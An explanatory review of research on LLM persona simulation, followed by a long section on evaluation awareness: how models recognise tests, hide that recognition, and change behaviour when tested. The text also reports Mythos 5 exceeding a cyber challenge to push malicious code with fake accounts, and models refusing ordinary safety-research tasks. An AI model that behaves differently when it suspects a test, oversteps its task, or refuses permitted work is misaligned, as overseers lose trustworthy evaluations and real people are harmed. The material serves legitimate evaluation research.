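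Lutz and colleagues compared nine prompt formats on five models. They identified the persona's group by a label, a list of categories, or a surname with a title, such as "Ms. Garcia". They assigned the role by telling the model to adopt it, asking the model to think of such a person, or presenting the details as answers in an interview. When the models described themselves in character, names and the interview format both reduced stereotypes, such as words about "resilience" for Black personas. Both also nearly stopped the models from slipping into other languages when playing Hispanic characters.

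The results were different on survey questions. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the average distance from the real distribution of answers was 0.14 with a label and a direct instruction, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The interview format reduced it to 0.12 with a label but left it at 0.14 with a name. So the best cue for writing a believable self-description may not be the best for predicting an opinion. The interview format may help because it presents the details as something the person says about themselves, but the experiment didn't test this.

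Different cues about the user can also lead to different conclusions about bias, as with names and dialects. In an example from *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-27B answered yes to a health question when it had no information about the user. When the user gave a name, it answered yes only to the man. When it was given an earlier conversation with the user instead, it answered yes to everyone.

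### Averages, spread and individuals

Suppose five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and three simulations try to reproduce their answers.

| | Answers | Average | Spread compared with the real answers | Average error | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Same answer for all | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0% | 1.2 | none |
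| Right answers, wrong people | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 3 | 100% | 1.6 | 0 |
| Cautious | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 45% | 0.8 | 0.89 |

All three simulations get the average right. One also gets the spread exactly right but can't be used to tell who gave which answer. Its average error is larger than that of the simulation that gives everyone the same answer, so a researcher who looked only at error would prefer the latter.

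Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, showed that this happens with real data. They compared models' predictions for specific people with simply predicting the average answer that other participants gave to the same question. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they also measured how much of the difference between people each model explained.

| Data and model | Model's accuracy (out of 100) | Accuracy of the average answer | Differences between people explained |
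|---|---|---|---|
| 18 new studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 survey, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 experiments, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was a better predictor than the models in every row. The election figures use GPT-3's original predictions from the study by Argyle and colleagues, but they cover four questions about attitudes instead of votes. The average has one unfair advantage, because someone has to survey people before calculating it. Even so, the models did worse despite having detailed information about each person, which the average ignores.

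People sometimes answer the same question differently at different times, so no model could explain all the differences between them. The Twin-2K-500 survey asked about 2,000 people some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Around 61% of the variation between people persisted, and the model explained only 5.3 of those 61 percentage points. Most of the persistent variation was specific to a person and a question, as when someone loves food in general but hates coriander. Descriptions of someone's overall personality are unlikely to capture such specific differences.

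More detailed personas helped only a little. In the 18 new studies, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1% of the differences between people with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic details, and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to other people in the same study, the figure fell below 0.04%, so the predictions did capture something about the individuals. But a regression on the same records explained 9%, which suggests that the records contained useful information the model did not use, although the regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1.

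Interviews give a model more information about a person than demographic details do. Ahn and colleagues describe work by Park and colleagues, who built simulations of about 1,000 people, partly from two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports 0.83 on a similar scale for simulations based only on interviews and 0.74 for those based only on demographic details. This nine-point difference is better evidence for the value of an interview than the 85% figure, because a high score is possible without information about the individual. On the Twin-2K-500 survey, predicting the average answer scored 92.6% by a similar calculation, while the model scored 89.0%.

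Making a model's predictions vary as much as people's answers doesn't necessarily make them more accurate for individuals. After researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the share of variation it explained through people's reactions to particular questions fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. It had become more like a simulation that produces a realistic mix of answers but assigns them to the wrong people. GPT-3's predictions had 99% of the human spread without this fine-tuning. This fits the idea that post-training narrows the range of answers, although the surveys were different and GPT-3's result covers only four questions.

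A simulated population can also contain unrealistic combinations of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far each real person's full set of 100 answers was from the nearest simulated person's. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the corresponding figure for distances between real people. A score of 1 means the simulated people match the real ones as closely as another sample of real people would.

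On a survey of Americans' values, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. Choosing each answer at random, in the same proportions as real people, scored 1.16, even though this method ignores connections between a person's answers. A statistical model that included connections between pairs of questions scored 1.04. Both methods used the real answers, which the language models didn't have. Correcting the language models' percentages for every question improved their scores only to between 1.13 and 1.15, so wrong percentages were just part of the problem. Stronger models, including GPT-5.4, didn't beat the statistical model either. Neither this study nor the one by Ahn and colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026.

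Many studies don't need to predict individuals. A treatment's effect in an experiment is a difference between two averages, so a model could predict it without being able to tell people apart. Kumagae and Kaneko cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. But even averages need checking, since GPT-4.1's average answer to a question in the 18 new studies was off by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. Researchers can use a small human sample to correct this sort of error, but according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the correction can't add information about individuals that the predictions lack.

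### Simulating privacy decisions

An AI agent that acts for someone may have to decide whether to share their data, which means predicting what that person would choose. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents Narriva, a system for making these predictions. A language model reads a person's answers to earlier survey questions and writes a short description of how they make privacy decisions. The system tests the description against those answers and revises it, then uses it to predict the person's answers to other questions.

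The predictions were up to 87% accurate for decisions about sharing data. Across five datasets, they were 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than predictions from a model given no information about the person. The descriptions worked about as well as the raw answers but used 80–95% less text, and people can read them to check whether they are fair.

The improvement is more informative than the 87%, because always predicting the most common choice could also score well. Some of the improvement could come from learning what people in general tend to choose, since most people's earlier answers would reveal this. Predicting each person's choices from someone else's description would show how much of the improvement depends on the individual.

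The descriptions are a model's summary, not the person's own words. Groschupp and colleagues, cited by Fawaz and colleagues, instead put users' own statements in the prompt, such as "I am very careful about sharing information". The model's answers then matched up to 88% of decisions about app permissions, but Fawaz and colleagues argue that such statements are less useful in unfamiliar situations. Ordinary writing may reveal even less. In Cho and Cheong's experiment, giving a model five of a person's online posts only modestly improved its imitation of their personality.

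Personas can also go out of date. Narriva's descriptions from one survey reproduced the overall results of another when the two were a few years apart, but did worse when the gap was nearly a decade.

### A worked design

Suppose a health service wants to use personas to predict who would let an app share their medical records. It asks 600 adults 20 questions about their background and past choices, which it can use to build personas, and 20 questions about sharing records. Four weeks later, it repeats the questions about sharing records to learn how consistent people's answers are. It chooses its prompts using 300 of the participants, and holds back the other 300 people's answers about sharing records until it has fixed the prompts, the models and the scoring.

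| Condition | What the model receives besides the question |
|---|---|
| No persona | Nothing |
| Irrelevant persona | A star sign and some hobbies, as long as the biography |
| Label | "A woman aged 68" |
| Name | An invented name typical of the person's age, sex and ethnicity |
| Biography | A paragraph of facts from the person's background answers |
| Someone else's biography | The same kind of paragraph about a random participant |
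| Interview | The facts from the biography, as answers to an interviewer |
| Own words | A paragraph the person wrote about privacy |

The biography and the interview contain the same facts, so any difference in their results must come from the format. The irrelevant persona controls for the effect of adding any text, which matters because Wang and colleagues found that star signs and random personal details could make a model's answers at least as varied as demographic labels did. If a person's biography predicts their answers no better than someone else's biography does, its details aren't helping.

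The team writes three wordings for each condition, including the one with no persona. With 300 people and 20 questions, that makes 144,000 answers per model, though far fewer of them are independent. The team also tests two methods that need no language model: the average answer from the first 300 people and a regression on their background answers.

For each question, the team then checks the average, the spread and the correlation with individuals' real answers. It compares the correlation with how well people's first answers predict their second answers. The invented results below show why the team should report each wording separately.

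| Correlation with individuals' answers | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's biography | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Label | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Biography | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The biography's average of 0.19 would hide that wording B does no better than a label. The team should also break the results down by persona, since a biography could work well for people under 40 and fail for those over 65, whom the service may most need to understand.

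The team should also decide in advance how accurate the personas must be for each use. Personas that only help to draft survey questions can be fairly inaccurate. If the personas are used to estimate how many people would share their records, the team might require the percentages to be within three points of the real ones in every age group. If they are used to make the choice for a particular patient, they should predict that patient's answers nearly as well as the patient's own earlier answers do, and better than the regression does.

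## What happens when a model takes an evaluator to be the author of its prompt?

One research team would write all the biographies in the health service's study, even though they would describe 300 people. A model that can infer a patient's age or schooling from a message may also infer that no patient wrote it.

Suppose a prompt puts an assistant in charge of an inbox with four emails at a company called Northfield Solutions. Sarah Chen wants a sales summary by noon. A manager writes that a new system will replace the assistant on Friday. Someone in IT has sent the administrator's password to the wrong address, and someone else mentions that nobody will check the logs this week. A real inbox would also contain newsletters, half-finished conversations and other emails unrelated to the assistant. In this one, nearly every detail bears on whether the assistant will misuse the password, so the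 prompt's author is most likely someone testing whether it will.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that someone is probably testing it. A model could infer that the emails are artificial without inferring a test, since novelists and writers of training courses also make up office emails. Even if it infers a test, it may not know what the tester wants. The tester may hope that the assistant reports the password, or may have no preference and want to know how the assistant would act in real use. A model that tries to please the tester could therefore guess wrong.

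How strongly a model should suspect a test also depends on what share of its requests come from testers. Suppose one request in 1,000 does, and testers are 500 times as likely as ordinary users to send an inbox like this one. Seeing the inbox then raises the odds of a test from 1:999 to 500:999, a probability of about 33%. If half of all requests come from testers, as might happen before a model's release, the same inbox makes a test almost certain.

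### Recognising a question and recognising a tester

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5-27B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They had another model record whether the reasoning mentioned that the prompt looked like a test question and, separately, whether it mentioned that someone might intend to evaluate Qwen.

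| Prompts | Mentions a test question | Mentions an intent to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 7.5% | 9.5% |

A multiple-choice question looks like part of an exam, but a student could have pasted it in while studying. The model may also try to infer why someone would ask for help with a crime, even though such a request doesn't look like an exam question.

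As the last row shows, Qwen also raised the possibility of a test with people who were presumably just using it, though some real users do test chatbots for fun. A high rate of suspicion in a test therefore means little without the rate in comparable real conversations.

### How well models recognise tests

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test. They drew these from 61 datasets, including public benchmarks such as MMLU, real users' conversations and records of agents at work. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a 0.83 chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. Models also did far better than chance at identifying what a test was measuring, which would help them guess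 what reply the tester wanted.

In a collection this varied, benchmark questions and real requests differ in subject as well as in who wrote them, which makes some of them easy to tell apart. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) held the subject constant in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and they started from records of their colleagues using Claude Code for ordinary work. A model summarised the task in each record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played the user and supplied the computer's responses while the model under test did the same task.

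When the researchers showed models a real record and a simulated one side by side, most models picked out the simulation less than half the time, and the best did so 62% of the time. The tasks were matched, so these models had little evidence to tell the records apart.

Models were much better at recognizing a test when the simulated task gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, and their explanations often mentioned how sensitive the situation was. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish clues in the task from clues in the environment, such as a simulated user who doesn't behave like a person or a suspiciously convenient tool. Researchers can improve the environment, and Sonnet 4.5 judged the institute's simulator less test-like than an earlier one, Petri, 74% of the time. The task is harder to disguise, because few real users ask a model to do anything so consequential.

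Those models date from 2025. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the institute's December report, covers newer ones. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

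The 96% is the share of runs in which the possibility came up. It isn't an accuracy rate, because every run was a test and the model had no chance to mistake a real conversation for one. A model that raised the possibility in every conversation, real or not, would score 100%. The figure also doesn't measure how confident Mythos 5.2 was, or whether the thought affected what it did next.

### Recognition that a model doesn't state

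Counting a model's remarks about being tested can also miss tests that it recognizes. Donnelly and colleagues cite an AISI comparison of two earlier models. When the testers asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the share of tests in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness had declined.

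Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models for signs that they recognize evaluation. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed in who was asking, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and computed the direction in each network's activity that separated the two. Using this direction at the best layer in each model, they could distinguish benchmark prompts from real conversations with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The benchmark prompts and the conversations also differed in topic, which may partly explain the score.

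At least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of awareness. Signs of awareness in a reply were almost unrelated to the internal signal for that prompt, with correlations below 0.19 in every model and mostly no better than for a random direction. But when the researchers pushed the internal state of four of the models towards "AI evaluator", the models generally remarked on tests more often.

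The distinction was already present in the two base models examined and became clearer after the first stage of post-training. Telling exam questions from letters helps a network predict text, so it could learn much of what it needs to recognise a test before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

### The model that wrote type hints for its testers

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety tests only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The behaviour they chose to vary was a harmless one, writing type hints, which are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of data a function expects.

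The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about itself. According to these documents, the model writes type hints during evaluations but not in ordinary use, and contact with a particular fictional evaluation company always means it is being tested. The researchers then trained the model further to use type hints in test settings. The finished model wrote type hints more often in apparent tests than in apparent ordinary use.

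Next, they computed a direction from the original model, before the special training, using pairs of prompts about users and evaluators. Heidari and colleagues later used the same pairs. Pushing the trained model's internal state along this direction, towards ordinary use, made it write fewer type hints, even when the prompt contained the cue that meant a test.

This shows that a model's habit can depend on its estimate of who is asking, and that changing the estimate sometimes lets researchers see how the model behaves without the habit. It also lets them check such methods because, unlike with an ordinary model, they already know what this one does when it doesn't infer that it is being tested.

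The experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces such habits, because the researchers supplied both the habit and a perfectly reliable cue. In ordinary training, the habit would have to arise by accident. A direction that removes type hints may also fail to remove a subtler change, such as taking more care over an ethical question.

Donnelly and colleagues removed the fixed cue and trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. When the prompt gave no information about the setting, the sign appeared on 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, and telling it that it wasn't being evaluated lowered both figures to near zero.

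The sign follows the idea of an evaluation, but on its own the model mostly applied that idea to exam questions. The sign's absence on HarmBench doesn't prove that the model took the requests to be real, since the original Qwen had sometimes suspected a test there. Existing methods for reading a network's activity couldn't predict the sign reliably. The best had a median score of 0.72 across four sets of prompts.

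### Does recognition change what ordinary models do?

*Value Leakage* (2026) measures how much models' own values bias their answers. For one task, the researchers ran the same prompts with and without an opening note that described each prompt as "part of a model evaluation" and "designed to test your behavior". The note greatly reduced the bias and made almost all the models mention evaluation more often.

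This matched comparison used models that nobody had trained to behave differently in tests, so it is more relevant to everyday use than the type hints. But the note could work as a request to be careful. To separate that effect from the effect of being told about a test, researchers could add a third version in which an ordinary user asks for a careful, unbiased answer. The note also announces the test, so the result doesn't show how a model behaves when it has to infer that it is being tested.

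Anthropic tried to change this inference in Claude Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness. According to akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, this made the model somewhat more willing to help with misuse and slightly more deceptive. The changes were consistent but not dramatic. Suppressing activity can also disturb other things a model does, so it is hard to attribute a small change entirely to the loss of awareness.

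Other results are mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which changing models' awareness of a test shifted their safety-related behaviour by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions. They also cite Knecht and colleagues, who added remarks about evaluation to open models' written reasoning, or removed them, and found that this had at most a small effect on the answers. Deckenbach and colleagues found that models trained on information about how evaluations work may behave more safely even when they never mention an evaluation. Together, these results suggest that a model's remarks about evaluation often have little effect on its behaviour, and that knowledge it doesn't mention can matter more.

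Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural tests, with access to the model's internal activity. A judge then scored whether the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The judge inferred this influence from the transcript and the readings of internal activity, without rerunning the test with the awareness removed. cheema points out that the published results also show little about which way the choices changed, or by how much.

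### When a model says that nobody is real

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 real internet access and a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the challenge in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

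Mythos 5's stated belief that the evaluator had written everything it saw, including the maintainer's messages, may have been more an excuse for attacking than a cause. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often did reason that the evaluator had written everything, but for invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

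Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the recreated incident, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test.

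A model may also behave well in both settings for the same reason. In AISI's earlier study, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the simulated tasks. AISI staff then got similar refusals in their own work, including one when someone asked Sonnet 4.5 to format text for the study. Two anecdotes can't establish a rate, but they are the right kind of evidence because nobody had set them up as tests.

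### When recognition makes a test misleading

Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share *r* of test runs and a share *f* of comparable real conversations. It behaves badly at rate *s* when it suspects a test and at rate *u* when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the two settings:

rate in real use − rate in the test = (*r* − *f*) × (*u* − *s*)

The test misleads only if both brackets differ from zero. The numbers below are invented, apart from the 96%.

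| Case | *r* | *f* | *s* | *u* | Rate in test | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves worse when it suspects nothing | 96% | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Behaves almost the same either way | 96% | 10% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Suspects real conversations just as often | 96% | 96% | 1% | 5% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

A recognition rate of 96% can accompany a nearly fourfold underestimate or no error at all. The case with no error is close to what cheema calls evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it. Souly and colleagues worry less about clues in the task when real users bring the same tasks, because the model would then be suspicious in real use too.

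Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is not a reliable way to estimate *s* and *u*. The model may mention tests mostly in the strangest scenarios, which could change its behaviour even if it didn't suspect a test, and it may recognise a test in some of the other runs without saying so. If a simulator restarts a conversation whenever the model becomes suspicious, as AISI's could, the final conversations are also a selected set. This is why Souly and colleagues reported results for every restart as well as for the last attempt.

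### Why invented askers are exposed

Many experiments on author cues put an invented biography before a benchmark question. Real users seldom describe their schooling, village and hobbies before asking a multiple-choice question about physics. Researchers intend the biography as a cue about the asker, but the combination is also a cue that a researcher wrote both parts.

An evaluation could then understate or overstate how differently the model treats less educated users. A model that infers a test of fairness may take care to treat a less educated asker well, hiding a difference that real users experience. If it infers a role-playing exercise, it may exaggerate the difference. When Claude answered Alexei's question about investing as though Claude also came from his village, it may have been continuing what looked like fiction.

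Some earlier results could also be explained by models recognizing a test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed prejudice against African American English, but not when researchers asked them directly about African Americans, which looks much more like a test of prejudice. The same pattern would arise if post-training had taught the models to avoid open prejudice with everyone, so it isn't, by itself, evidence that they recognized a test.

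Taking an evaluator to be the author probably affects a model's accuracy less than its refusals, bias or honesty, because a student and a tester both want the right answer to a physics question. Comparing two personas is also more reliable than comparing one persona with no persona, provided that both look equally artificial. If the model reacts to an artificial biography in the same way whoever it describes, the reaction cancels out. It won't cancel out if a retired fisherman with broken English seems more obviously invented than an office worker.

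Before interpreting a result, researchers can check whether the model can tell that their invented messages come from a test. They could show it each invented message beside a real one on the same subject, as AISI did with coding sessions, and ask which came from a test. If the model identifies one persona's messages far more often than another's, a difference in its answers to the two personas may partly be a response to the researcher. Where real users have agreed to share their requests, researchers can also compare the model's answers to them with its answers to similar invented users.
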